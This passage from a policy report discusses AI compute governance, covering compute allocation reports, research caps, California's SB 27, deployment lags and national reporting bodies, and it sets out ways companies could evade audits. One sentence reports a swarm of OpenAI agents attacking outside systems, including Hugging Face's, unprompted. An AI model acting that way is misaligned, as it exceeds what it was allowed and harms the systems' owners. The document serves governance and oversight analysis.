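They assumed that the companies used Nvidia's H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100. They also assumed that the chips ran at 15–35% of that speed in pretraining and cost $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. A run at the lowest utilisation and highest price costs almost five times as much as the same run at the highest utilisation and lowest price. For reinforcement learning, the article gives a utilisation of 5–20% in the main text but 1–10% in the appendix, and the lower range would make the final runs more expensive.

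MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because much of it depends on one model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the share falls to 12.2%, which is a lower bound because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Z.ai's filing covers only the computing it bought from other companies.

The comparison is also based on spending, and experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably make up a larger share of all operations than of spending. Even so, although the three companies differ greatly in size and business, each spent more than three-quarters of the money on something other than final runs. A regulator who counted only final runs would miss most of the research.

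This split also affects how quickly others can catch up. If most of the money goes to finding out what works, a competitor who already knows can repeat the result for much less. That competitor should then spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax did, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

These figures mostly predate companies' use of AI agents to do part of their research, which is the second reason for looking at the whole budget. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to help build the next generation of AI. He calls this recursive self-improvement. An agent that writes code for new experiments runs on a finished model, so its work is inference and adds nothing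 to that model's training compute. A company could speed up its research considerably in this way without starting a large training run.

### From a log of jobs to a published report

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the most detailed design for an allocation report. The design starts with a database in which the company logs every workload and its chip-hours.

Suppose an employee asks an AI agent to find a better way of training a model, and the agent starts ten experiments. The company logs the agent's own work as internal inference, recording the model it runs on, the number of tokens, the transcript and links to the ten experiments. It logs each experiment as research, with its owner, code, data and a link back to the agent. An auditor can then trace the work from the agent to its experiments or from an experiment to the agent. For a customer's request,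 the company records the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether it will later use the text for training. It keeps the transcript unless it has promised the customer not to store any data. Programs that monitor other workloads have separate entries that link to those workloads.

The company then converts its chip-hours into one unit, such as H100-hours, and adds them up. Running 1,000 chips for 96 hours counts as 192,000 H100-hours if each chip has twice the computing power of an H100. The ratio depends on the measure of performance, so Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the ratios they use.

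Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the workloads by purpose. The most important distinction is between work that makes AI more capable and work that does not. The company also estimates its idle compute so that the categories add up to its total. Idle compute includes spare chips kept for breakdowns, chips out of service and new equipment not yet running.

The company publishes the result in a report, perhaps every two weeks. The report lists the shares, how the company and its auditor arrived at them, which discrepancies the auditor could not resolve and how large the error might be. It also briefly describes, say, 30 projects not classed as capabilities research, which the company picks at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to its compute. If a tenth of the compute in that group actually went to capabilities research, a sample of 30 would have a 96%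 chance of including at least one mislabelled project (1 − 0.9^30), though someone would still have to recognise it from the description.

Finally, a third-party auditor verifies the report. Dean and Larsen would first add the reports to the safety plans that California's SB 53 already requires, then move them into documents where false statements have serious legal consequences, such as financial disclosures. They expect the move to improve the reports even before an auditor sees them, because a chief executive who is liable for the numbers will want staff to check them.

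### What a cap of 20% would change

Dean and Larsen illustrate the report with two invented examples, one for a company that is not pacing and one for a company that is. The first divides its compute like this:

| Use | Share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% |
| Serving customers, where the output later helps to train models | 2% |
| Serving customers, other | 19% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
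| Research that does not add to capabilities | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

They count the first two rows together as capabilities work, which takes 66% of compute in the first example. In the second, capabilities work takes 20%, serving customers takes 51%, and other uses take the remaining 29%, compared with 15% in the first.

For a company with a million H100-equivalents, the change would cut the number used for capabilities work from 660,000 to 200,000, or by 70%. Progress would probably slow by less than that, since the company would cancel its least promising experiments first. The compute for customers would more than double. This makes the proposal easier to accept than an order to switch chips off, because the company can earn money with the chips it takes away from research if it has enough paying customers to use them.

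A cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research delays growth in the amount but does not stop it. If the company's compute grows 3.3-fold a year, as the world's AI capacity has done since 2022, 20% of it after one year will equal 66% of it today, so capabilities research will have as many H100-equivalents as before the cap. The company's research compute will always be a year behind that of a company that keeps using 66%. To hold capabilities research at 200,000 H100-equivalents, a regulator would have to keep lowering the cap, to about 6% after one year and 2% after two.

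A percentage cap applies the same limit to companies of all sizes, as a share of their compute, but it leaves the biggest one with the most research and gives every company a reason to buy more chips. An absolute cap would avoid this problem, but at first it would stop only the largest companies and let smaller ones catch up. Mowshowitz reports that Roon, a pseudonymous commentator on AI, has mixed feelings about California's bill because it includes a percentage cap.

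### Do other rules need such reports?

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues with "medium" confidence that nearly every pacing proposal less extreme than switching off the chips needs allocation reports. He reasons that even a rule that only demands safeguards has to restrict a company that fails to provide them, for example by stopping its large training runs. The company can evade the restriction by doing the forbidden work on chips that auditors do not monitor, or by misleading them about the chips they do. Auditors therefore need to know about all of the company's compute and what it is used for.

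One of his examples is a deployment lag, a rule that bars a company from using a new model in its own research for a set period. The rule does not mention compute, but to enforce it, auditors must check that no internal workload is running the model, which means telling internal use from customer use on every chip. They must also make sure that the company does not get the same research done through outside accounts. Similarly, to enforce a rule that requires approval before a training run, auditors have to know that no unapproved run is taking place elsewhere.

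The argument is convincing about the need for a complete inventory, but less so about the need for percentages. An auditor enforcing a deployment lag has to know which model each chip is running and why, but not whether research takes 30% or 60% of the total. Lifland partly accepts this point when he says that public disclosure is desirable but less necessary than the verified records behind it. He also calls the reports "necessary (or at least highly desirable)" for the rules he lists, and for some of those rules "highly desirable" is more accurate. A government can enforce a law without seeing everything if fines are high and employees who report violations are protected, just as it can collect taxes without watching every sale. Rival governments that do not trust each other have fewer such means of enforcement and would need much more complete records.

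Many AI rules are also not meant to slow research. A government can require companies to report accidents, hold them liable for damage, or test a product before its release without knowing how they divide their compute. Lifland's claim is about pacing and should not be extended to AI regulation in general.

Lifland also claims that pacing works much better if it slows algorithmic progress as well as training runs. If a company has to postpone a run but can continue its experiments, it accumulates better methods that it hasn't yet used. He calls this a software overhang. When the run goes ahead, the company can apply all of these methods at once, which may cause a sudden jump in capability. Others could also steal the methods before then.

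Denain and Wu's figures fit the claim, because delaying final runs would have left about 90% of OpenAI's 2024 research spending unaffected. A recent case also fits the claim. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next pretraining run by six weeks while other research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model this delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, although he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The result is not independent evidence for his argument, because his group built the model and its assumptions about what drives progress largely determine the answer.

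### Capabilities or safety?

How much an allocation report reveals depends on how its categories are defined. Dean and Larsen count a workload as capabilities work if it makes AI more capable at all, even if it also makes AI safer. This includes experimenting with algorithms and data, generating and filtering training data, training better models, and any internal use of AI for these purposes. They admit that they cannot define the category crisply and that there are many borderline cases. They consider the definition good enough if a company cannot gain much capability from compute classified as something else.

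If a team trains a model to admit when it does not know an answer, the model becomes both more honest and more useful to customers, so this definition counts the work as capabilities. Much practical safety research has such side effects. Under a cap, it would compete for compute with the next product, and a company in a hurry might cut it first. A narrower definition of capabilities would protect this research, but it would also let a company describe much of its ordinary product development as safety work.

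Some proposals combine a cap with a required minimum for safety research. Companies would still be tempted to call a project safety work, because the label saves room under the cap and also helps to meet the minimum. An auditor who understands chips and accounting cannot judge such cases alone. The audit also needs someone who understands the research, and that person will sometimes disagree in good faith with the company about its purpose.

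### Unrecorded compute and an error of 6%

The other weakness is that the log may leave out some compute. Suppose a company reports a million H100-equivalents, with 20% used for capabilities work. If it also uses 100,000 unreported ones entirely for capabilities, the real share is 300,000 out of 1.1 million, or 27%. Checking the logged workloads would not reveal this, so the auditor has to compare the log with purchases, rental contracts and electricity use. A chip register would supply a total from a source the company does not control.

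Reported compute can also be incomplete because a developer might benefit from research that a supplier, partner or customer carries out on its own chips. Dean and Larsen are most worried about this and about misclassified research, because neither requires anyone to lie outright. Staff who want the numbers to look good may settle each doubtful case in the company's favour. Dean and Larsen therefore suggest that companies state in their reports that they do neither of these things. They also warn that executives may deceive the auditor, or that employees may hide work from their own leadership.

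They do not think the basic procedure would be reliable if a company were under strong pressure to cheat, but they argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even then. No such system exists yet, so this estimate will remain uncertain until auditors have tried the methods on a real company.

Allocation reports with an error of 6% could support a cap on research much better than a ban on large unapproved training runs. If the error is 6% of the company's total compute, a company that reported 20% for capabilities could in fact be using 26%. That is nearly a third more than the limit, but still far below the 66% in the example without pacing, so most of the slowdown would remain. However, a large unapproved run could fit within the same error. By Epoch AI's estimate, 6% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a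 run of 10^26 FLOP in about four weeks.

Even so, 6% would be much more precise than what outsiders know today. Epoch AI's 90% range for OpenAI's total compute extends about 25% in either direction, and estimating how the company divides that total adds further uncertainty.

### SB 27

On 7 December 2026, California State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. It combines reports on how companies divide their compute with two direct limits on research. The bill's sponsors are the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe the bill in detail in *Analyzing SB 27*. They support it and have advised the Secure AI Project on it, but they list its weaknesses at length.

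The main duties apply to "very large frontier developers", companies that have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $1 billion on frontier research, including staff pay, in the past twelve months. Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories but did not name them, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). MiniMax and Z.ai, which spent $141 million and $216 million a year on research compute, would have been well below the spending threshold.

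These companies would have to publish monthly reports on their most advanced models. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the reports would show how compute is divided among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. They would also describe what the models can do and include surveys of employees, with questions about how much AI speeds up their work.

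The first limit would cap the percentage of its compute that a company may use for frontier research, including training, experiments and AI agents. The second, a deployment lag, would bar the company from using a new model to automate frontier research for a set time after the last change to the model's parameters. During that time, the company could still train and test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security. The bill as introduced leaves both numbers blank, so no one can say how much it would slow companies down. Lifland and colleagues hope for a year or so, which they call quite optimistic.

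Both limits would start on 1 April 2027. From July, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services could restrict the pace of progress in other ways, such as limiting the internal use of models that automate AI research or requiring a minimum share of compute for safety. It would have to justify these steps with formal findings and consider less burdensome ones first. Focal News reports that the office would review the cap and the lag every quarter. These reviews could address the growth of companies' total compute if the office is willing to keep lowering the cap.

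White says in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that independent evaluators would verify the monthly reports. According to Lifland and colleagues, verification would become compulsory only on 1 October 2028, eighteen months after the limits take effect, and the regulator would have no power to audit companies in the meantime. During those eighteen months, the state would enforce the cap using numbers that the companies had calculated themselves.

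The companies would also have considerable freedom in how they calculate the figures they report. SB 27 measures compute in operations and lets each developer choose the method, whereas Dean and Larsen use converted chip-hours. Suppose a company divides its chip-hours equally between training, at 40% of peak speed, and answering customers, at 10%. Training then takes 50% of the chip-hours but 80% of the operations the chips perform. If the company instead counted the operations the chips could have performed at peak speed, training's share would be 50% again. Companies with several kinds of chip would have even more choice. A cap has little meaning until the law specifies which of these numbers it limits.

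Lifland and colleagues are most concerned that both limits exempt models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, because a company could move much of its research to these models as they improve. They recommend removing or revising the exemption. They also worry that research could move to companies outside the law, and that a cap beginning in April might come too late. Their median forecasts for an AI that can fully automate AI research fall in 2027, the earliest in May.

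Fines could reach the greater of $1 million or a percentage of global annual revenue for each violation and each day. The introduced version also leaves this percentage unspecified. The percentage matters because a fine of $1 million a day would add less than 1% to what Anthropic already spends on computing.

Several employees of the companies that SB 27 would restrict have welcomed it. Mowshowitz lists Jason Wolfe and Leo Gao of OpenAI among the supporters, along with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who hopes Google will back the bill. Mowshowitz also endorses it. He writes that a year earlier he would have feared it would be applied clumsily or excessively, but he now considers the danger urgent enough to take that risk. Newsweek notes that the draft federal AI law could conflict with some of California's proposals.

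### Different ideas of pacing

*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) defines pacing as choosing how fast AI develops, and distinguishes it from safety legislation. Its supporters agree on little else. Someone who dislikes detailed safety rules, for example, might still want slower progress because it gives society time to adapt and makes a harsher crackdown less likely. Leicht describes three methods: limits on inputs such as compute, safety standards that a company must meet before it continues, and limits on how much progress a company may make at a time. He would use all three in sequence. He writes that input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but that they also seem fairly easy to game.

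In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe AI is possible. But he also thinks companies must slow down enough to deal with the risks. One reason he gives in his first essay is a recent incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, without being asked to. He fears that a more capable swarm with similar faults could cause catastrophic damage. He argues that slowing down could greatly reduce the danger, even if it gained only a year or two for research on controlling AI.

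He proposes that AI legislation follow five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or to use it internally.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A speed limit prevents AI from building its own successors without human involvement. It could take the form of a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a much more capable model to improve future ones.
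5. The law paces the frontier of AI.

The fourth principle resembles the deployment lag in SB 27. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version. In the second essay, Amodei also asks that any federal law leave states free to go further in most areas and that companies remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with him on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but considers even the standards Anthropic sets for itself badly inadequate.

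In his reply to the essay, Lifland welcomes the waiting period but asks for a longer one. His group's model predicts that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months, with a wide margin of error. He disagrees more strongly about the main method, preferring a cap on research compute, whereas Amodei sees more promise in blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Amodei's approach targets danger more directly, but officials would have to decide each time whether a model is safe enough, and tests are often a poor basis for that decision. A cap doesn't require officials to judge each model's safety, but it also slows harmless research as a result.

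They also differ over how much time is needed. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and so will probably require an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate that agreement. Amodei also wants cooperation with China, but Lifland reads the second essay as implying that the right choices at home could be enough.

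In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay, David Karpf (2026) argues against giving the industry the leading role. He accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine and agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he says Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Amodei is not worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company can revise them when they become inconvenient.

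Karpf's main example is the embedded evaluators, which Amodei had compared to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have influence because the law requires their presence and the government can impose heavy fines. An evaluator invited by the company has neither advantage. If the evaluator earns a fifth of what the employees at the next desk earn, Karpf expects the evaluator to apply for a job there eventually. If the company's funders pay the evaluator a competitive salary, the evaluator depends on them. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse.

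In his second essay, Amodei partly addresses this by calling for laws that would bind every company, including his own. The conflict of interest remains, since a company that helps write the rules can still favour those it already meets. The same objection applies to allocation reports, which could come from an auditor the developer chooses and pays. Lifland would prefer government support for the auditors. SB 27 would require the audit, but Becker said when he introduced the bill that the cost of independent evaluation was still undecided.

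## National bodies that collect compute reports

Chip registers, cloud records and allocation reports need an institution to receive and check them. A US state can create one, as SB 27 would in California, but most plans give the job to a national government, which also controls export licences and has intelligence services. The United States tried this nationally for less than fifteen months. The European Union has a permanent office for it, and several American proposals from 2026 would restart the national effort in different ways.

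### The first calls for a public measuring body

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark made an early case for governments to have their own staff and infrastructure for measuring AI continuously, beginning with small pilot projects, because legislation takes years and AI changes within months. They focused mainly on what AI systems can do and how the systems affect people. Calls to count computing power became prominent only later.

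In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also called for new regulators to track highly capable systems and large pools of computing power. In a May 2023 post cited by Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI's leaders proposed a threshold based on capability, or on resources such as compute, as a starting point for governing superintelligence. The same month, Microsoft wrote that a compute threshold might be the best option available. In July, Gillian Hadfield and two co-authors called for a national registry of large AI models.

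### The American reporting duty

President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government, among other things, make companies answer questions about industries important to national defence. The order gave the Department of Commerce 90 days to begin requiring reports from two groups.

Developers of models above the order's compute threshold had to describe their current and planned training, who held the models' parameters, how they protected those parameters from theft, and how the models had performed in safety tests. Anyone who acquired or owned a cluster above the speed threshold had to report its existence, location and computing power, which amounted to a simple national register of the largest clusters.

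In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Act to make developers of the most powerful systems report to the Department of Commerce. The department's export control agency, BIS, ran a pilot survey that year and proposed a detailed rule in September. The rule would have required companies to tell BIS every quarter whether they had carried out a training run or acquired a cluster above the thresholds, or planned to do so within six months. Companies would then have had 30 days to answer BIS's questions. BIS expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies.

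The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order and many others on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. By then the government had received the first reports and the answers to the pilot survey, but it did not publish them, and such answers are generally confidential under the Defense Production Act. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how complete the reports were or whether any official used them.

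The duty on developers may have covered few models, if any. Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI estimated was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, came out in February 2025, a month after the revocation. It was unclear whether the duty on clusters covered even xAI's Colossus site, because neither the order nor the proposed rule settled which number format to use when measuring a cluster's speed. The 100,000 H100s that xAI announced for the site in 2024 were just under the threshold at their 16-bit speed and well above it at their 8-bit speed.

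The order's history mostly shows how much a reporting duty depends on its legal basis. An old law let a president create the duty within 90 days, but his successor could end it in a day. Drafting the detailed rule took more than ten months, which was most of the time the administration had left. Compute reports also become more useful as they accumulate, because officials can compare a company's latest figures with its earlier ones and ask about sudden changes. A body that has to start again after an election can't build up that record. However, the duty affected at most 15 companies, so administering it was not a large task, and it was revoked because policy changed, before anyone could judge how well the system worked.

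### The EU's AI Office

The European reporting duty is set by legislation, so a new Commission cannot revoke it on its own. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the compute threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. Companies plan their largest runs in advance, so a notice may be due before training ends.

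The AI Office can also request the technical documentation that developers have to keep. For models above the threshold, this includes the number of operations used in training, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. But the Act does not require companies to report their clusters, their total number of chips or how they divide compute between research and customers. A company could double its computing capacity without telling the Office, as long as it did not train a new model that required a notice.

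The EU's rules apply to models that companies place on the European market, so a laboratory outside Europe that kept its strongest model for its own research would have a good argument that it did not have to give notice. Biden's order covered development, whether or not the company intended to sell the model.

The public gets less information than the Office. The Act requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets, but does not require it to publish how much compute each one took.

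The Act let the Commission demand information, evaluate general-purpose models and fine their developers only from 2 August 2026, after the duties had taken effect. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply. By December 2026 the Office had held its full powers for four months, too short a time to judge how it will use them against a company that withholds information. Europe adopted the law in June 2024 and took more than two years to reach a stage that the American order was meant to reach in three months, but the European system has lasted.

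### Chinese platforms for sharing computing power

The Chinese state registers computing power mainly for economic reasons. Local governments and state companies built many data centres during the AI boom, and much of the capacity stood idle. In 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published an action plan to connect the country's public computing centres by 2028, with common standards and identifiers for computing resources. The state-backed China Computing Power Platform combines information from provincial platforms so that officials and customers can find spare capacity.

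A data centre with idle chips has a reason to register, because it may gain customers, but a company hiding a training run has a reason not to. The plan is also mainly about public computing power, so a private company's own cluster need not appear on the platform. Under China's safety rules for chatbots, companies file their public services separately, with the Cyberspace Administration. The platforms are therefore not the kind of tracking body that Western researchers propose. But identifiers, common units and reporting channels are much of what such a body would need, and the Chinese government could use them for oversight.

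### What the American proposals of 2026 would reveal

American politicians and investors put forward several new plans in 2026. They differ widely in what they would let the government see.

| Proposal | Who would report, and to whom | What the report would reveal about compute |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | Developers of advanced AI, to a new federal department | Development plans, which could include planned compute |
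| Greg Jensen's proposal | Companies with more than 5% of American or world AI compute, to a supervisor | Potentially each company's total |
| Draft Great American AI Act | Frontier developers, to a centre in the Department of Commerce | Which developers have models above the threshold |
| Barragán–Beyer bill | Operators of AI data centres above 50 megawatts, to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Environmental data from which others could estimate capacity |
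| White House accord | Internal teams and auditors, to the company's own board | Nothing to the government |

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would give the government the earliest view of a new model. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a scientific and technical board. Companies would have to submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that development of the most advanced systems would stop until the department had issued its rules, and that some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

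The bill would ban AI systems based on their abilities. In Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, superintelligence includes any system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The bill would also ban systems with certain warning signs, such as the ability to deceive people or modify their own functions. Officials cannot test for these abilities before a model exists, so the department would need something it could check in advance to decide which plans deserve the closest attention. Planned compute is an obvious candidate.

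Greg Jensen, co-chief investment officer of the hedge fund Bridgewater, suggests treating any company with more than 5% of American or global AI compute like a systemically important bank, which regulators supervise more strictly because its failure could damage the whole economy. He would also consider a cap on how much compute one company may hold, which he compares to the limits on positions in some financial markets, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (杨, 2026, *算力已成不可或缺的基础资源，桥水：应对AI算力巨头进行监管*).

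A rule based on a company's share of the world's compute requires counting the world's total as well as the company's own. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the world then had 15 million, OpenAI's share was 11.6%, and Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta's AI laboratory were also above 5%. But Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips made up 3% of the world's compute implies a total of about 22 million. With that total, Meta's laboratory falls below 5% and Anthropic is barely above it. Jensen's rule also depends on how it defines control of compute. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, so a rule that counted only the chips a company owns would cover their cloud providers and miss two of the leading developers.

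Bridgewater also wants regulators to interview laboratory staff regularly about safety risks, and proposes a 35% tax on the use of AI. HedgeCo's *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI “Token Tax” to Fund Citizen Equity Stakes* (2026) reports that critics doubt whether anyone could measure this use. If the tax authority could measure it, the government would gain a record of companies' inference sales, which none of the bills would provide. Bridgewater has a financial interest in AI policy, although it acknowledges that its proposals would apply to it too.

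### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the draft Great American AI Act, which would give a basis in law to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an existing body in the Department of Commerce. CAISI would license private auditors to examine large frontier developers. Developers would report critical safety incidents to CAISI within 15 days, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office.

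The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) uses compute to decide who has duties but requires little information about it. A developer's public report on a new model would cover the model's release date, languages, intended use and risk assessments, among other things, but not its training compute. CAISI would have to follow AI progress and report to Congress every year on trends in computing infrastructure and chip supply. It would rely for much of this on public information or on what companies chose to give it. Epoch AI already produces estimates from similar material, though CAISI could also ask the intelligence services for help.

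In July the two representatives turned the part on frontier models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced with four colleagues (Rep. Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would move the main powers from CAISI to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would keep a public registry of large developers. A large developer is a company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development (Rep. Trahan's office, *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

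The registry would show which companies have passed the threshold, but not how far they passed it or how many chips they have. The largest developers would need an auditor with access at any time to their unredacted records. The auditor could find out about a company's compute, but its task would be to judge whether the company's precautions are adequate.

The under secretary could raise the compute threshold by rule, which would help if cheap computing brought too many harmless models above it. The summary mentions no power to lower the threshold. Anthropic disclosed in December that most of its 2026 models had taken less than 10^26 FLOP, and Congress would have to pass an amendment to include them.

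The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. These disclosures could reveal work by AI agents that isn't included in the compute count for a training run.

### Learning about compute from environmental reports

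The Barragán–Beyer bill, the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, could reveal more about computing capacity than the two bills on frontier AI, even though it does not address dangerous models. It would apply to any facility, or connected group of facilities, that houses AI infrastructure and has a peak load or rated capacity above 50 megawatts. Operators would report their full environmental impact to the EPA every year, and the reports would be public except for confidential business information, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

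Based on the figures for Amazon's cluster, 50 megawatts can power about 40,000 H100s. At the speed of Meta's Llama run, they would perform 10^26 FLOP in

10^26 ÷ (40,000 × 400×10^12) ≈ 6.3 million seconds, or 72 days.

The cluster threshold in Biden's order corresponds to about 100,000 H100s, or 125 megawatts, so the bill, with its threshold of 50 megawatts, would cover considerably smaller sites. Researchers could also estimate computing power better from the energy figures in the reports than from satellite pictures of cooling equipment. But newer chips do more work per watt, so a site just below 50 megawatts will be able to hold more computing power every year unless Congress lowers the threshold.

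Environmental reports would also be a poor warning system. A company could finish a 72-day run months before its next report was due. If it failed to report, the EPA would first ask it to correct the problem and could penalize it only after another six months. The bill sets no penalty amount and provides no extra money for the work. A secret project with 11,000 H100s would use about 14 megawatts and would not have to report. The EPA also would not learn whether a site trains models or serves customers.

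The bill goes further than its 2024 predecessor in the Senate, which would have created only a voluntary reporting system and set no size threshold. Concern about electricity prices has since drawn far more political attention to data centres. In September 2026 the House voted 417 to 3 for a different bill, on who pays to connect data centres above 100 megawatts to the grid, but Broadband Breakfast reports that it stalled in the Senate.

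None of these bills is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no action on that bill by September beyond its referral to two House committees. The wider Great American AI Act is still a draft. Newsweek notes that the next Congress begins on 3 January, and bills that have not passed by then lapse and must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control the House, which improves the Barragán–Beyer bill's prospects there but does not guarantee a Senate majority or the president's signature.

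### The White House accord

President Trump chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. It describes four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) lists in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use.
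2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it as well.
4. A committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that staff fix the problems.

Reports went to the Department of Commerce under the 2023 executive order, but they go to the board under the accord. The outside audit could improve safety inside a company that takes it seriously, but the accord creates no regulatory requirements, and its four layers don't include a count of chips or training runs for the government. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but a government that wanted to do so would have no compute records from the accord to start from.

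### An existing agency or a new one

An existing agency can start sooner than a new one. BIS already knows the chip trade and has handled a pilot survey on AI, and CAISI has staff who test models. The draft Great American AI Act would let CAISI pay technical experts as much as the Vice President earns, which is high for a government post but far less than many researchers earn at a leading laboratory. The bill would also authorise $100 million a year for three years, about what Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure in a day. That sum could fund a lot of work at a body that only collects and checks compute reports, since it would not need large clusters of its own. The budget would be tight if the same staff also had to test frontier models, write standards and license auditors.

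A new department would take longer to set up, since it would need offices, senior officials and rules before it could review its first plan. It would also compete with companies and other agencies for the same few experts. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, developers would have to wait out this delay, because the pause would last until the rules were ready. This would protect the public if the department started late, but it would also let an administration prolong the pause by failing to build the department. Casar responds to supporters of voluntary commitments that no other industry sets its own limits according to its own tolerance for risk.

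An agency's legal powers matter more than whether it is new. Under the draft, CAISI would mostly write voluntary standards, while the FRONTIER Act's under secretary could make binding rules within a narrow field. According to the official summaries, neither would have an explicit duty to collect compute totals. Congress could add that duty to either bill in a few lines, such as by requiring every registered developer to report its owned and rented chips each quarter. This would revive much of what BIS proposed in 2024 and write it into law.

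Companies will report more openly if their figures are kept confidential, but confidentiality can make the figures useless. The Great American AI Act draft exempts information that companies give CAISI from public records requests. It also bars any federal, state or local government from using the information "to regulate an activity of such entity". If a voluntary report revealed that a company was secretly preparing an enormous training run, officials might be unable to act on it. The clause could also interfere with the draft's own audits, since an auditor may count as an organisation able to evaluate advanced AI, and CAISI is supposed to refer problems from audits to the Attorney General. A narrower clause could protect trade secrets and still let regulators use the data to enforce the law.

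Industry could influence either kind of agency. One danger for CAISI is a mixed mission, since the draft would have it maintain American leadership in AI and speed up AI adoption while also measuring the risks. The United States once had the Atomic Energy Commission both promote and regulate nuclear power, and Congress split the two functions in 1974 after years of criticism. A new agency could begin with a clearer purpose, but it would still hire people from the companies it supervises and lose staff to them.

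Political donations are another danger. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the accord, and he and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026). The donation does not prove that OpenAI bought influence. Trump has said he is considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but has not named any members. If he can choose and dismiss them as he likes, they will have little protection from his donors. The FRONTIER Act would provide a modest safeguard by having the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, review its auditors' independence from the industry every year.

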